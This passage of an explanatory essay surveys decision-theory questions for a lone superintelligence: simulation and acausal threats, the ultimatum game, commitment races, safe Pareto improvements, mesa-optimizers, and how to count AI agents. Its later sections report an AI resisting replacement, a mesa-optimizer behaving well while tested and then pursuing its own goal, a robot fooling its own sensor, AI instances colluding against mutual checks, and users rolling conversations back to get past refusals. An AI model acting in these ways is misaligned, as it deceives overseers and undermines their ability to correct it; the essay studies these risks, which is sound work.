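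Yudkowsky doubts that "error" is the right word if a million copies really exist. Most of the AIs with those observations would then be in simulations, so a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would not remove the AI's belief that it is probably in one. He suggests making the AI check with something a distant mind cannot affect, such as a physical switch the programmers can press.

### Should the AI think about them at all?

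Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends the more drastic remedy of designing the first AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period". Besides false beliefs about the AI's surroundings, the article lists three dangers. A detailed model of a hostile superintelligence might escape from the AI's control. The AI might give in to blackmail by an agent it has only imagined. And its model of an alien civilisation might contain conscious beings who suffer, which Yudkowsky calls mindcrime.

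The designer would have to stop the AI from pursuing a question that arises naturally in science, since anyone who asks why we see no signs of other civilisations has to think about what they might be like. Christiano thinks the attempt is futile, because people already imagine these scenarios and a sophisticated AI will too. He expects a capable AI to think about how it thinks, and would rather it learned to judge which thoughts it can handle safely. Yudkowsky worries about an AI that has enormous computing power but deliberately uses only part of it. Such an AI might contain a model of a hostile mind that doesn't limit itself in the same way.

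The AI could think about simulators but follow a policy of acting as though it were not in a simulation. This would remove the simulators' influence without banning the AI from thinking about them. The AI would also forgo any reward they offered, so an AI that maximized expected utility would need a reason to adopt the policy.

Yudkowsky's advice applies only to AIs that are not "Sovereigns", his term for AIs that act in the world with full autonomy. It suits an assistant that designs medicines, and he says he knows of no task for such an AI that requires thinking about distant superintelligences. But the singleton in the institute's original plan was a Sovereign, so nobody would have the authority to decide which questions it should avoid. It would also be choosing what to do with a large part of the universe, and if acausal trade works, a ban on thinking about distant superintelligences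 would make it miss the gains from that trade.

Bostrom's 2024 draft gives almost the opposite advice. He argues that we could have both moral and self-interested reasons to respect the norms of a "cosmic host", and to make any superintelligence we build a "good cosmic citizen" that respects them too. The cosmic host is whatever entity or group has preferences or agreements that prevail at the largest scale, which could include superintelligences, simulators or gods. It could influence regions beyond its control by basing what it does in its own region on a model of what others do in theirs. Its members could coordinate with one another in the same way, and norms might result.

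Bostrom suggests that the host may care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about which goals it has. Human goals may be relatively welcome because they are easy to satisfy. Most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1 per cent chance of 100, and an AI with such preferences, like the forest and cathedral AIs, has much to gain from trade. He also argues that the host may prefer that people solve alignment before they build superintelligence, but may oppose delays that greatly increase the chance that humanity never builds it.

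*What can we say about the cosmic host* addresses whether the idea is testable and says that it rests on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced AIs want, whether aliens are rational and expand, and whether different minds come to think alike. Bostrom's advice depends more on these assumptions than on the existence of distant minds. He allows that the host's members could be working at cross-purposes, in which case there might be no norms to follow. Even if there are norms, a designer has no way to observe them. She could build a modest, lawful and cooperative AI, as Bostrom recommends, but she would have good reasons to do that even if there were no distant minds.

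## Would a superintelligence without rivals need to handle threats and bargaining?

An AI that controlled everything within its reach would have nobody nearby to bargain with. In a 2018 Facebook discussion, the AI researcher Michael Cohen argued that such an AI's decision theory would therefore hardly matter. He was more than 99 per cent sure that an aligned superintelligence would secure a good future for humanity even if it started out with causal decision theory (CDT). It would soon replace CDT, but he trusted it to choose the replacement. He wanted researchers to move from decision theory to other problems, such as how to give an AI goals about the outside world.

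Part of Cohen's case was that the first superintelligence would have no challengers. If its abilities had no limits, it would gain a decisive advantage and make sure nobody ever built a rival. A more limited AI would have to prevent rivals too, or its success wouldn't count as lasting. Once designers know how to build an AI that can do this, he argued, they gain nothing more by giving it a better decision theory. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, makes the more cautious claim that a single dominant actor lowers the chance of conflict, at least after it has become dominant.

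Yudkowsky agreed with Cohen about AI built for a limited task. He thought the first system should carry out such a task, stopping the next, unaligned AI from destroying the world three months later. This system could plausibly use CDT if it thought only about things close to it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every field, and could not freely rewrite itself. But he considered CDT unsuitable for the ambitious AI of the 2004 plan. When dealing with a CDT agent, an agent with a logical decision theory (LDT), such as FDT or UDT, could take $9.99 of every $10 that the two might gain by cooperating.

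### Dividing ten dollars

Yudkowsky's figure comes from the ultimatum game, in which two players have $10 to divide. The proposer offers a split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. They play only once.

Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* treats the game as a simplified model of trade without competing offers. Suppose the only used car for sale in a town is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer. A sale at any price in between creates $3,000 of value. A buyer who refuses to pay more than $5,300 is offering the seller $300 of that value, the equivalent of offering $1 out of $10 in the game.

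Under CDT, the responder accepts an offer of one cent because it leaves her a cent richer than rejecting it would, and she accepts any other positive offer for the same reason. She also accepts under EDT, because once she has seen the offer, her answer is no longer evidence about what it will be. Under LDT, she considers that the proposer may have predicted her answers before making his offer. If he uses CDT and can predict that she will reject anything below $9.99, he offers her $9.99, since he would rather have a cent than nothing.

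These are the results when each player can predict how the other decides, with the proposer's share first:

| | Responder uses CDT or EDT | Responder uses LDT |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer uses CDT or EDT** | $9.99, $0.01 | $0.01, $9.99 |
| **Proposer uses LDT** | $9.99, $0.01 | no agreed answer |

If two LDT agents both use the policy that works against CDT, the proposer insists on keeping $9.99 and the responder insists on receiving $9.99, so both get nothing. According to Arbital, nobody has derived a formal solution to this case.

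A CDT agent that accepts a cent is still a cent better off than if the two had never met. An AI that did this in every deal would miss most of the gains from trade but keep what it already had, so Cohen could still call the result a success. Threats can do more damage. In 1984 Parfit imagined a man and a woman on a desert island. The man has a bomb that would kill them both, and the woman knows he always carries out his threats. If she never does what she expects to be worse for her, he can make her work for him as long as her life stays at least barely worth living. She can escape this by becoming someone who ignores threats and making sure he knows it, because he would then gain nothing by threatening her.

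Parfit thought it was rational for her to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it. If the man forgot that she had changed and threatened her again, she would refuse and they would both die. Causal decision theorists take a similar view of Newcomb's problem.

### Would the AI's replacement do any better?

A CDT agent can see the value of ignoring threats and rejecting low offers, provided it can change itself before the other agent examines it. Cohen asked why an AI that was alone and free to rewrite itself couldn't make this change long before any dangerous opponent appeared.

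Yudkowsky answered that the AI would install son-of-CDT, which still treats a prediction as fixed unless the rewrite physically affects it. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The CDT agent considers building a successor that rejects unfair offers.
2. It predicts that an LDT agent will ignore this and offer a cent to whatever it builds.
3. It sees no physical action that would change the LDT agent's policy, so it treats the policy as fixed.
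4. Against that policy, a successor that accepts the cent does better than one that refuses it, so the CDT agent builds one that accepts.
5. The LDT agent adopted the policy because it had worked out steps 1 to 4.

In step 3, an agent using LDT would notice that the opponent's policy depends on the result of this same calculation, so it would build the successor that refuses.

Cohen doubted that an opponent could specify which agents the policy applies to. If it applied to every agent created after the first CDT agent, it would apply to everyone, since at least one human causal decision theorist has lived. He asked whether an LDT agent would also get only a cent if its programmer had an ancestor who believed in CDT. Yudkowsky replied that son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT. Cohen answered that it could be almost any algorithm, because what a CDT agent builds depends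 on which opponents it expects. If an opponent would treat some possible successor fairly, the CDT agent would build that successor.

Linda Linsefors added that the LDT agent would need to know the successor's history. The successor could hide that history, perhaps by making the LDT agent believe the successor had always used LDT, or by leaving its own origin uncertain.

These objections are strong when the rival appears later on Earth. That rival would learn about the first AI from evidence the AI could alter, and a CDT agent can see the value of altering it. The objections are weaker when the rival is a distant superintelligence that estimates how AIs elsewhere probably begin, because nothing the AI hides would change that estimate. But the estimate might be too rough to identify this AI's decision procedure.

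Causal decision theory (CDT) protects a lone AI from some distant threats. A CDT agent gives in to a threat only if doing so would cause the other party to hold back, and it can't cause anything in a galaxy that its signals never reach. A superintelligence there that understood this would gain nothing by threatening the AI. But an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation run by the superintelligence might still give in, because doing so could affect what happens to it.

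Yudkowsky also saw a reason to study LDT even if the first AI uses CDT. Designers who restrict what a CDT agent thinks about need to know which thoughts would be dangerous, and he thought they could learn this from LDT, the more advanced theory. He compared them to programmers choosing a sorting method. He would have more trust in someone who understood quicksort but chose the simpler mergesort because it was easier to debug than in someone who chose mergesort because it was the best method she thought she could understand.

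### Refusing at random

Arbital describes an informal proposal by Yudkowsky for two agents using logical decision theory (LDT) in the ultimatum game. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If she rejected every lower offer, she would get nothing from a proposer who honestly thought her fair share was $4.99. If she accepted every offer, a proposer who predicted this would offer her a cent. So she always accepts $5 or more, and accepts lower offers with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing on average by making them.

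If the proposer keeps $6, she accepts with a probability just under 5/6. He then expects just under 5/6 × $6 = $5, slightly less than he would get from an even split. One formula for the probability of accepting an offer of q dollars is

p = (5 / (10 − q))<sup>1.01</sup>

Because the exponent is slightly above 1, the proposer's expected share falls slowly as he keeps more:

| Proposer keeps | Chance she accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
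|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

A proposer who offers $4.99 loses the deal only about once in 500 games, so small honest disagreements do little harm. Larger ones do more harm. When he offers $4, both players get nothing about one time in six. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no other possible outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Random refusal does not always produce such an outcome, because both players would have gained from the deals that are refused. Yudkowsky proposed random refusal after Armstrong had proved that no bargaining rule can always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome without giving agents a reason to lie about their utility functions.

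The proposer can also randomize. Against a responder who accepts only $9 or more, he can offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. The responder then gets $4.50 on average, less than she would have got by accepting an even split.

People punish low offers more harshly than this. In one study, responders accepted 96 per cent of $5 offers, 79 per cent of $4 offers and 45 per cent of $3 offers, so a proposer who offered $3 would average $3.15. Arbital suggests that this harshness could make sense if some people are pushovers. Suppose most responders accept $3 offers 70 per cent of the time, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in 14 accepts them 90 per cent of the time instead, offering $3 becomes more profitable than offering $5.

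### Racing to commit

Random refusal discourages greed only if the proposer takes the responder's rule into account when choosing an offer. Each player would rather have the other adapt to its rule. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes what can follow among "consequentialists", his term for agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how the present situation came about. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and give in to credible threats themselves, so each gains by committing before it learns what the others have done.

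In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight on. Clifton uses these payoffs:

| | Column swerves | Column drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row drives straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Let s be the probability that Column drives straight. Swerving is worth −s to Row, and driving straight is worth (1 − s) − 10s = 1 − 11s. Row does better by driving straight if s is below 1/10. If Column visibly throws out her steering wheel, s becomes 1 and Row does better by swerving. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

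The order in which an agent learns things is what matters, and it can differ from the order of events. Once an agent works out what another has committed to, it has to take that commitment into account, so it has a reason to make its own commitment before thinking about the other agent at all. Two superintelligences could race to commit by modelling each other, even if they never exchange a signal.

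The danger is that agents make permanent commitments before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but judge fairness by different formulas. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into a war.

The formulas need not differ by much. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of material. The first values its share at the number of units it gets, and the second at the square root of that number. The *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives the first AI 66.7 units. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could gain, gives the first 61.8. If the first AI insists on the Nash solution and the second on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they demand 66.7 and 38.2 units, or 104.9 in total. With random refusal, the second AI could accept the first's demand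 with probability just under 61.8/66.7, or about 93 per cent, and war would be unlikely.

Kokotajlo thinks people might wish they had built a paperclip maximizer if their aligned AI ended up in such fights across the universe. He isn't certain the problem is serious, but thinks it could be, especially if acausal trade is possible.

One commenter objected that a commitment is useless if the other side doesn't know about it. In the game of Chicken, a driver can put on a blindfold so that she can't see whether her opponent has thrown away his steering wheel. An AI that refused to model distant minds could protect itself from their commitments in the same way.

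Yudkowsky objected that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He would refuse a greedy demand with the same probability however early the other player made it. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably cope, but he wasn't confident that people would build AIs like that. Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, doubted that there was a good solution even in theory. He couldn't see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how either, and had only described properties that a solution should have.

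### Why updatelessness does not settle it

Updateless decision theory (UDT) seems to remove the need to hurry, because an agent can wait, think, and then do what it would have wanted to commit to earlier, but it doesn't rule out conflict. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that updatelessness could prevent some blunders, such as committing to a demand before noticing an obvious compromise. But if two updateless agents both disregard what they learn about each other's demands, they are in effect playing Chicken without seeing each other. Each drives straight if its prior probability that the other will do so is below one in ten. Their priors need not agree, so both may drive straight and lose 10.

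Superintelligences could go to war even if some peaceful deal would leave both sides better off, because each has to choose its policy before it knows how the other will act. If an agent expects nearly everyone to back down, the policy with the highest expected utility may occasionally lead to disaster.

Yudkowsky says he invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two rational superintelligences would have to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he suggests being equally suspicious of commitment races. DiGiovanni thinks the two problems differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would like to replace mutual defection with mutual cooperation, and reading each other's code can help them do it. In bargaining, the players can agree that war is wasteful and still want different peaceful deals.

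He also questions the advice to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This works if nearly every agent does it, or if opponents choose their demands in response to it. But an agent that follows this rule won't adjust it to suit its opponents' demands, because they could then exploit it, and the opponents may refuse to adjust their demands for the same reason. Even if both use the same decision theory, they may start with different priors or simplify the same calculation in different ways. DiGiovanni still expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he thinks people who make the usual arguments for this are too confident.

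He is also unconvinced that LDT agents will end up with more resources than CDT agents, since a CDT agent can commit to any policy it expects to benefit from. A commenter on the post replied that a CDT agent that did this would be behaving like an LDT agent, and that one that failed to commit before a counterfactual mugging would do worse than an LDT agent.

The reply is right only about predictors that a commitment can influence. For an AI with no rivals nearby, the predictors it couldn't influence this way would mostly be distant minds or people who had studied its original code.

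### Safer games

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed the *safe Pareto improvement*, a way to make a disagreement less harmful without settling it. It replaces one game with another that leaves no player worse off, and may leave someone better off, however they would have played the original. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes a friend of Alice and Bob who must choose which of two games the pair will play. If one game is a safe improvement on the other, the friend can choose well without knowing which equilibrium Alice and Bob will reach.

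Suppose two owners send programs to play Chicken for them. The owners could fit better bumpers, so that each loses 2 instead of 10 in a crash. But each program would then drive straight whenever it thought the other had less than a 1/2 chance of driving straight, where the threshold used to be 1/10. A program that would have swerved might now cause a crash, so the change isn't safe.

Instead, the owners could fit brakes that stop the cars just before a crash, so that each owner loses only 2, and instruct both programs to keep valuing that outcome at −10. The programs face the same choices as before and should make the same moves. If they would have crashed, each owner now loses 2 instead of 10, and otherwise nothing changes.

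This relies on an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. Two games are *isomorphic* if their players and actions can be matched up so that the incentives are the same. The assumption is that players will reach matching outcomes in two isomorphic games if neither game has an action that is always worse than another. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a different method, called renegotiation. Each player's new program first works out what the default programs would have done. If the result is wasteful, the new programs switch to an outcome that is better for both players.

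*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies *token games*, in which the moves have no effects of their own but the players have bound themselves to act on the result. The paper also considers letting players destroy some of their own utility, transfer utility to each other, or make insurance-like contracts with an outsider. In its experiments, these methods did substantially better than earlier ones.

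For example, the two drivers could each announce "swerve" or "straight" instead of driving. If both announce "swerve", an insurer pays each of them ½. If only one does, the drivers act on their announcements and the insurer pays 1 to the one who swerves. If both announce "straight", they both swerve in fact, and each pays the insurer 4½. The payoffs become:

| | Column announces "swerve" | Column announces "straight" |
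|---|---|---|
| **Row announces "swerve"** | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| **Row announces "straight"** | 1, 0 | −4½, −4½ |

Every payoff is half the original plus ½. This leaves the incentives unchanged, so "straight" is still the better choice only when s is below 1/10, but no payoff is lower than before and most are higher. The insurer breaks even if both drivers announce "straight" one time in ten.

Each side must also be willing to take part. DiGiovanni raises this problem for another of Yudkowsky's proposals, in which two sides that disagree about fairness make a series of concessions. With each offer, the side making it gives up more than it did in the last, and the other side also ends up slightly worse off. They eventually meet at a deal that is wasteful but better than war, and neither can gain by starting from a greedier idea of fairness. DiGiovanni imagines a paperclip AI that is confident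 a friendly AI would back down without the procedure. The paperclip AI may refuse to use it, because it expects the friendly AI to demand more once war is no longer a risk. The friendly AI could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the paperclip AI had refused.

An AI in a world with several powerful agents could use safe Pareto improvements to make conflict less destructive. These improvements would be harder to arrange with distant superintelligences, which cannot sign a contract or inspect each other. Each would have to predict which improvement the others had adopted, and they could also disagree about which one to adopt.

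### Could the AI repair its own decision theory?

Since researchers haven't solved these problems, they might leave them to the AI. A LessWrong user later asked why the early institute hadn't planned to do this. A seed AI would begin with many flawed parts and replace them as it improved. It could notice, as the researchers had, that its decision theory left it open to exploitation or kept it from cooperating with distant superintelligences, and then fix it.

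One reply was that the decision theory an AI ends up with depends on the one it starts with. Suppose an AI and its exact twin play the Prisoner's Dilemma from galaxies that can't exchange signals, with the payoffs used earlier. A CDT agent deciding how to rewrite itself sees that its edit can't affect the twin, so it installs a program that defects. The twin does the same, and they get 1 each. An EDT agent treats its own edit as evidence about the twin's, so it installs a program that cooperates, and they get 2 each. Even after examining its decision theory carefully, the CDT agent sees no reason, by its own standards, to change it in this case.

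Another commenter concluded that decision theories are more like values than factual beliefs, because greater intelligence need not lead agents to the same one. He suggested making an AI avoid actions that rely on a decision theory people might reject after reflection, and having it help people work out their own view. Someone else thought this overstated the differences, since agents with different prior probabilities can still come to agree under the right conditions. He guessed, though not confidently, that most real minds would end up with one broad class of decision theories.

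Dai replied to the user that he would also prefer the AI to solve decision theory for itself, by doing good philosophy. Yudkowsky had rejected this approach in 2012. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows what procedure would give the right answer, and that someone who did know could probably find the answer without much computing power. He therefore thought an AI's answer to a philosophical question would be very unreliable if its designers had no idea how to solve the problem themselves.

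Yudkowsky's argument is strong against a designer who claims that a particular program will certainly find the right answer. It is weaker against handing the problem to an AI that reasons about philosophy as people do, since people have made some progress without first knowing the correct procedure. But such an AI might also repeat people's mistakes.

Dai regards this as a serious risk. He worries less about the AI settling on CDT or son-of-CDT than about it making a subtler mistake. For instance, while still working out how to bargain, it might simulate another agent for too long in trying to understand it. The other agent would then have a reason to commit to accepting only a deal that favours itself, because it could expect the AI to discover the commitment and give in.

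## Is a single superintelligence one agent on the inside?

A superintelligence could face multi-agent problems even if nobody predicts its choices, no rival can reach it, and it has no reason to think about distant minds. It would have no one to bargain with or be threatened by, but it would still have many parts and act for billions of people who disagree. Its parts might pursue different goals, or pursue the same goal without knowing what the others are doing. It might also be unable to give all those people what they want.

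### Parts with goals of their own

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems of an agent that is a physical part of the world it acts on. One of these is *subsystem alignment*, or keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. The problem arises because no machine thinks in a single step, so an agent has to split a hard task into smaller ones, and each part then works on its own task rather than the whole.

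One example is a house-building agent that creates a sub-agent to build the stairs. If the sub-agent cares only about stairs, it may use timber that the roof needs. It should care about stairs only as far as they serve the house. But a sub-agent that understood everything about the house would be a second house-building agent, so splitting the task would have saved no work. The sub-agent needs a simpler goal that still serves the main one, and nobody has a general way to write such a goal.

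Parts of an agent can also conflict when one judges another's work. Demski and Garrabrant sketch an agent in which one part forms beliefs and another chooses actions, using those beliefs to measure its success. Suppose the action-choosing part of a cleaning robot does whatever makes the belief-forming part most confident that the room is clean. Scrubbing the floor raises that confidence to 90 per cent. Taping a photograph of a clean room over the camera raises it to 99 per cent if the belief-forming part is fooled, and lowers it to zero if it isn't. The robot therefore scrubs as long as the belief-forming part would spot the photograph more than about one time in 11. If the action-choosing part learns to make photographs that are spotted less often than that, the robot stops cleaning.

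Demski and Garrabrant say an agent lacks robustness to relative scale if its parts stay honest only while they are equally capable. They admit that treating the parts as separate agents isn't very realistic. They also think designers could probably handle parts that people fully designed and subgoals that an AI deliberately set.

The harder case is when a machine searches for a program to solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve. It tries many programs and keeps the ones that score well, which is roughly how machine learning works. A program that scores well may itself search for solutions, with a goal of its own. Demski and Garrabrant call the outer search the *base optimizer* and such a program a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is the opposite of "meta"). For example, a search for something that makes pizza may find a program whose goal is to knead dough and chop ingredients. The two goals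 lead to the same behaviour during testing, but elsewhere the program may keep kneading when nobody wants pizza.

A capable mesa-optimizer might also realise that it is being tested. It would then have a reason to score well until the test ended and pursue its own goal afterwards. Whether the outer search keeps the program depends on a forecast of what it will do later, and the program can choose its behaviour with that forecast in mind. The conflict of goals and the dependence on a prediction both arise inside one machine.

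Testing alone can't rule this out. Demski and Garrabrant imagine looking for a program that outputs only 1s, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs output 1s for a very long time and then a 0. The longest delay before the 0 among programs of a given length grows faster than any computable function of that length, so a tester who can't understand the code might have to watch for an unimaginably long time. Keeping only fast programs doesn't help, because a slightly longer program can output 1s for far longer before its first 0.

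An agent can have parts without being in conflict with itself, since a part such as a sorting routine has no aims. The danger comes from searching among programs powerful enough to have aims. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an AI might work problems out instead of searching so widely, but they ask how anyone can solve a problem that isn't yet understood without trying things. The institute's seed AI would have met many such problems, so its designers couldn't assume that it would never develop parts with other goals. However, nobody has shown that every superintelligence must contain such parts.

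### Parts too far apart to consult

Parts with exactly the same goal can still fail to coordinate if they can't consult each other in time. A superintelligence that spread to other stars would have this problem permanently, because one part would wait at least 20 years for an answer from another part 10 light-years away.

The delay also matters over much shorter distances. *An argument for expecting distributed, multi-agent AI systems* points out that a small delay is long for a system that thinks fast. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth, and a processor that takes a billion steps a second completes 67 million in that time. Different parts of the system therefore have different information at any moment. The essay predicts that this will produce separate individuals, and so a world of many agents. That goes too far if the parts keep the same goal,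 because different information alone gives them no reason to conflict, although they still have to coordinate their separate decisions.

Suppose one AI has stations East and West, ten light-years apart. A probe to a third star is worth 10 to it, and a second probe adds nothing. Launching costs 1 if local conditions are good and 8 if they are bad. Each station has an even chance of good conditions, independently of the other, and sees only its own. These are some of the rules they could follow:

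| Rule | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Both stations always launch | 1 |
| East always launches and West never does | 5.5 |
| Each station launches only in good conditions | 6.5 |
| Both know all the conditions, and the cheaper station launches | 7.25 |

Without a shared rule, each station might expect the other to launch, so neither would. A common policy fixed in advance, as in UDT 1.1, prevents this. Before the stations separate, the AI can work out that the third rule is the best one available when they can't exchange messages, and give it to both.

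Sharing a policy does not give East access to what West has seen. Under the third rule, both stations launch a quarter of the time, which wastes 1. Neither launches another quarter of the time, which loses 2, because even an expensive launch would have been worth that much. Together these failures lose 0.75 on average, which is the whole gap between the third rule and the fourth. The stations could avoid them by reporting their conditions and waiting ten years for the messages to arrive, but this would help only if the delay lost less than 0.75.

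A policy fixed in advance also covers only the situations that the AI considered before the stations separated. Over ten years, each station may discover something the policy doesn't cover, and may also rewrite itself to think better. East then has to judge whether West's later versions still follow the old policy, which is again the problem of trust between successive versions, and East can examine only code that is at least ten years old. The AI could forbid its stations to change, but then they couldn't improve their thinking after they left.

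### The people it serves

The AI of the 2004 plan would act on the extrapolated wishes of humankind, and those wishes might conflict even if the machine had no internal conflict at all. The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard account of how one agent can act for many people. Suppose that each person maximizes expected utility, that everyone agrees about the probabilities, and that the agent never passes over an option that would be better for everyone. The agent then acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities:

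U = w<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub>

Each U<sub>i</sub> is one person's utility function, and each w<sub>i</sub> is a weight of zero or more. The sum is a single utility function, so an agent that maximizes it is as unified as an agent that serves one person.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose Ann values a swimming pool at 10 and a library at 4, while Ben values the pool at 0 and the library at 8. With weights of one half each, the pool scores 5 and the library 6. But a utility function has no natural unit, so Ann could describe the same preferences as 100 and 40. The pool would then score 50 and the library 24. Somebody has to decide how Ann's units compare with Ben's, and they have opposite interests in the answer.

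Harsanyi's sum also assumes that people agree about the facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks what happens when they don't. He imagines two nations deciding whether to build one extremely powerful AI together or race to build their own. They have different goals and expect different things to happen, even though each has already taken the other's beliefs into account. Both want the AI's policy to be Pareto-optimal.

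Critch proves that, for some pair of starting weights, such a policy must always choose the action a that maximizes

w<sub>1</sub> · P<sub>1</sub>(h) · E<sub>1</sub>[U<sub>1</sub> | h, a] + w<sub>2</sub> · P<sub>2</sub>(h) · E<sub>2</sub>[U<sub>2</sub> | h, a]

Here h is everything the AI has observed so far, P<sub>1</sub>(h) is the probability the first party assigned in advance to those observations, given the AI's actions, and E<sub>1</sub> is an expected value according to the first party's beliefs. The AI therefore judges what is good for each party by that party's own beliefs, and over time it gives more weight to the party whose beliefs better predicted what the AI observed.

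Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5. Alice gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.8, and Bob gives it 0.2. If it rains, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Only the ratio matters, so the AI can rescale the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. If it stays dry, Alice's rescaled weight is 0.2 and Bob's is 0.8.

Critch shows why both would want this with an example about a cake, in which the disagreement concerns how a robot's sensors will see it. It works with the weather too. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, and the AI decides who gets it after seeing whether it has rained. The table gives the weighted total for each choice:

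| | Alice gets it all | They share it | Bob gets it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights fixed at 0.5 and 0.5** | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| **Shifted weights after rain** | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| **Shifted weights after a dry day** | 6 | 20 | 24 |

With fixed equal weights, the AI always divides the cake, and both get 20. With shifting weights, Alice gets all of it after rain and Bob does after a dry day. Each thinks they have a 0.8 chance of getting the whole cake, so each expects 24. In effect, the AI has settled a bet that both were happy to make. Unequal fixed weights don't help, because they either leave the cake shared or favour the same person whatever the weather.

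If Alice and Bob never change their forecasts and it rains for ten days, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is 4<sup>10</sup> to 1, so Bob has less than a millionth of the total. He would keep more if he adjusted his forecasts in response to the weather.

Even this AI is formally a single agent. Critch shows that it behaves as though it were unsure whether it was in a world where Alice's beliefs are correct and her utility is the right thing to maximize, or one where both are true of Bob. He calls the variable that links beliefs to values in this way a fiction, but his result still means that a designer can give a machine two principals without putting two competing agents inside it.

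Under extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's AI would correct Fred's mistake about the diamond and give him box B. Critch's AI would do the same if it had looked inside the boxes and Fred would accept what it saw. The two approaches differ when people would still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Critch's rule lets them bet, while Yudkowsky asks what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. That might end the disagreement, in which case Harsanyi's sum would apply again.

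The bet is easier to justify to the people who bargained over the AI than to everyone the AI would serve. Most people covered by the 2004 plan would never negotiate its terms, and someone who never agreed to a bet could reasonably object to losing influence because it rained.

Pareto optimality is also a weak requirement. Critch notes that an AI that served Alice and ignored Bob would meet it, so the parties still have to bargain over the starting weights, and each will refuse a deal that leaves it worse off than no deal. If the AI learns what people want by asking or watching them, they may have reason to mislead it. Alice might overstate how well she could do without Bob to get a larger weight. Even a superintelligence that nobody could threaten would have to allow for this whenever its goal depended on what people told it.

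### What counts as one AI today

The AI systems of the 2020s are the first for which the number of agents is a practical question. Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) compares them to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from one root system. Each trunk is a separate tree in the sense that cutting it down leaves the others standing, but the grove is also a single organism.

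Kulveit describes several things people might mean by "one AI". It could be what a user talks to in a single conversation, or the trained model that produces thousands of conversations at once. It could be a family of models that keeps its name and character through many updates. A character might even move to a different model if someone trained that model on enough examples of how the character talks. Kulveit also considers treating all the leading systems as a loose collective, since their developers train them in similar ways on similar data. *How to Count AIs*, an article about legal liability, adds that a "single" AI agent is often a group of instances based on multiple models.

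Whether we treat a system as one agent or several affects any safety plan that sets AIs against each other, for example by having one check another's work. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hard to stage because whatever controls each hand knows too much about the other. Two instances of one model might be similarly poor opponents. They could even cooperate without exchanging messages, if each expected systems like itself to act in a certain way and took that as a reason to do the same. Copies cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by the same evidential reasoning, and a model could reason this way without anyone having programmed a decision theory into it.

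*The Artificial Self* (2026), by Raymond Douglas, Kulveit and others, found that telling an AI to adopt a different identity could change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. An AI that identified with its model's weights might resist being replaced, while one that identified with the whole family of models might see replacement as growing older. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, cautions that a model's readiness to adopt a particular boundary around itself doesn't show that the boundary is real.

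*The Artificial Self* also describes a case in which one system has to coordinate with itself. A user who meets a refusal can often roll the conversation back to a point the AI remembers nothing beyond, and try another approach. If the AI explained its refusal in detail, the user may be able to use that explanation against the earlier state of the same AI. The paper concludes that such an AI should reveal less each time and rely more on fixed policies, much as the distant stations did.

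*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that many instances of AI agents under test had communicated and acted together. This is weak evidence about how an ideal singleton would work on the inside, because the developer had chosen to run many instances with separate tasks and separate memories, and the designer of a singleton could arrange its parts differently. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents seemed to consider each other peers, an attitude they might have picked up from human writing about colleagues. No one had given them a precisely defined goal and shown that it would survive self-modification, as the institute hoped to do for its AI. Their cooperation also doesn't show how many agents there were, since one agent with many bodies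 could have behaved the same way as many agents with a common aim.

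## Why did these results leave the singleton premise in place?

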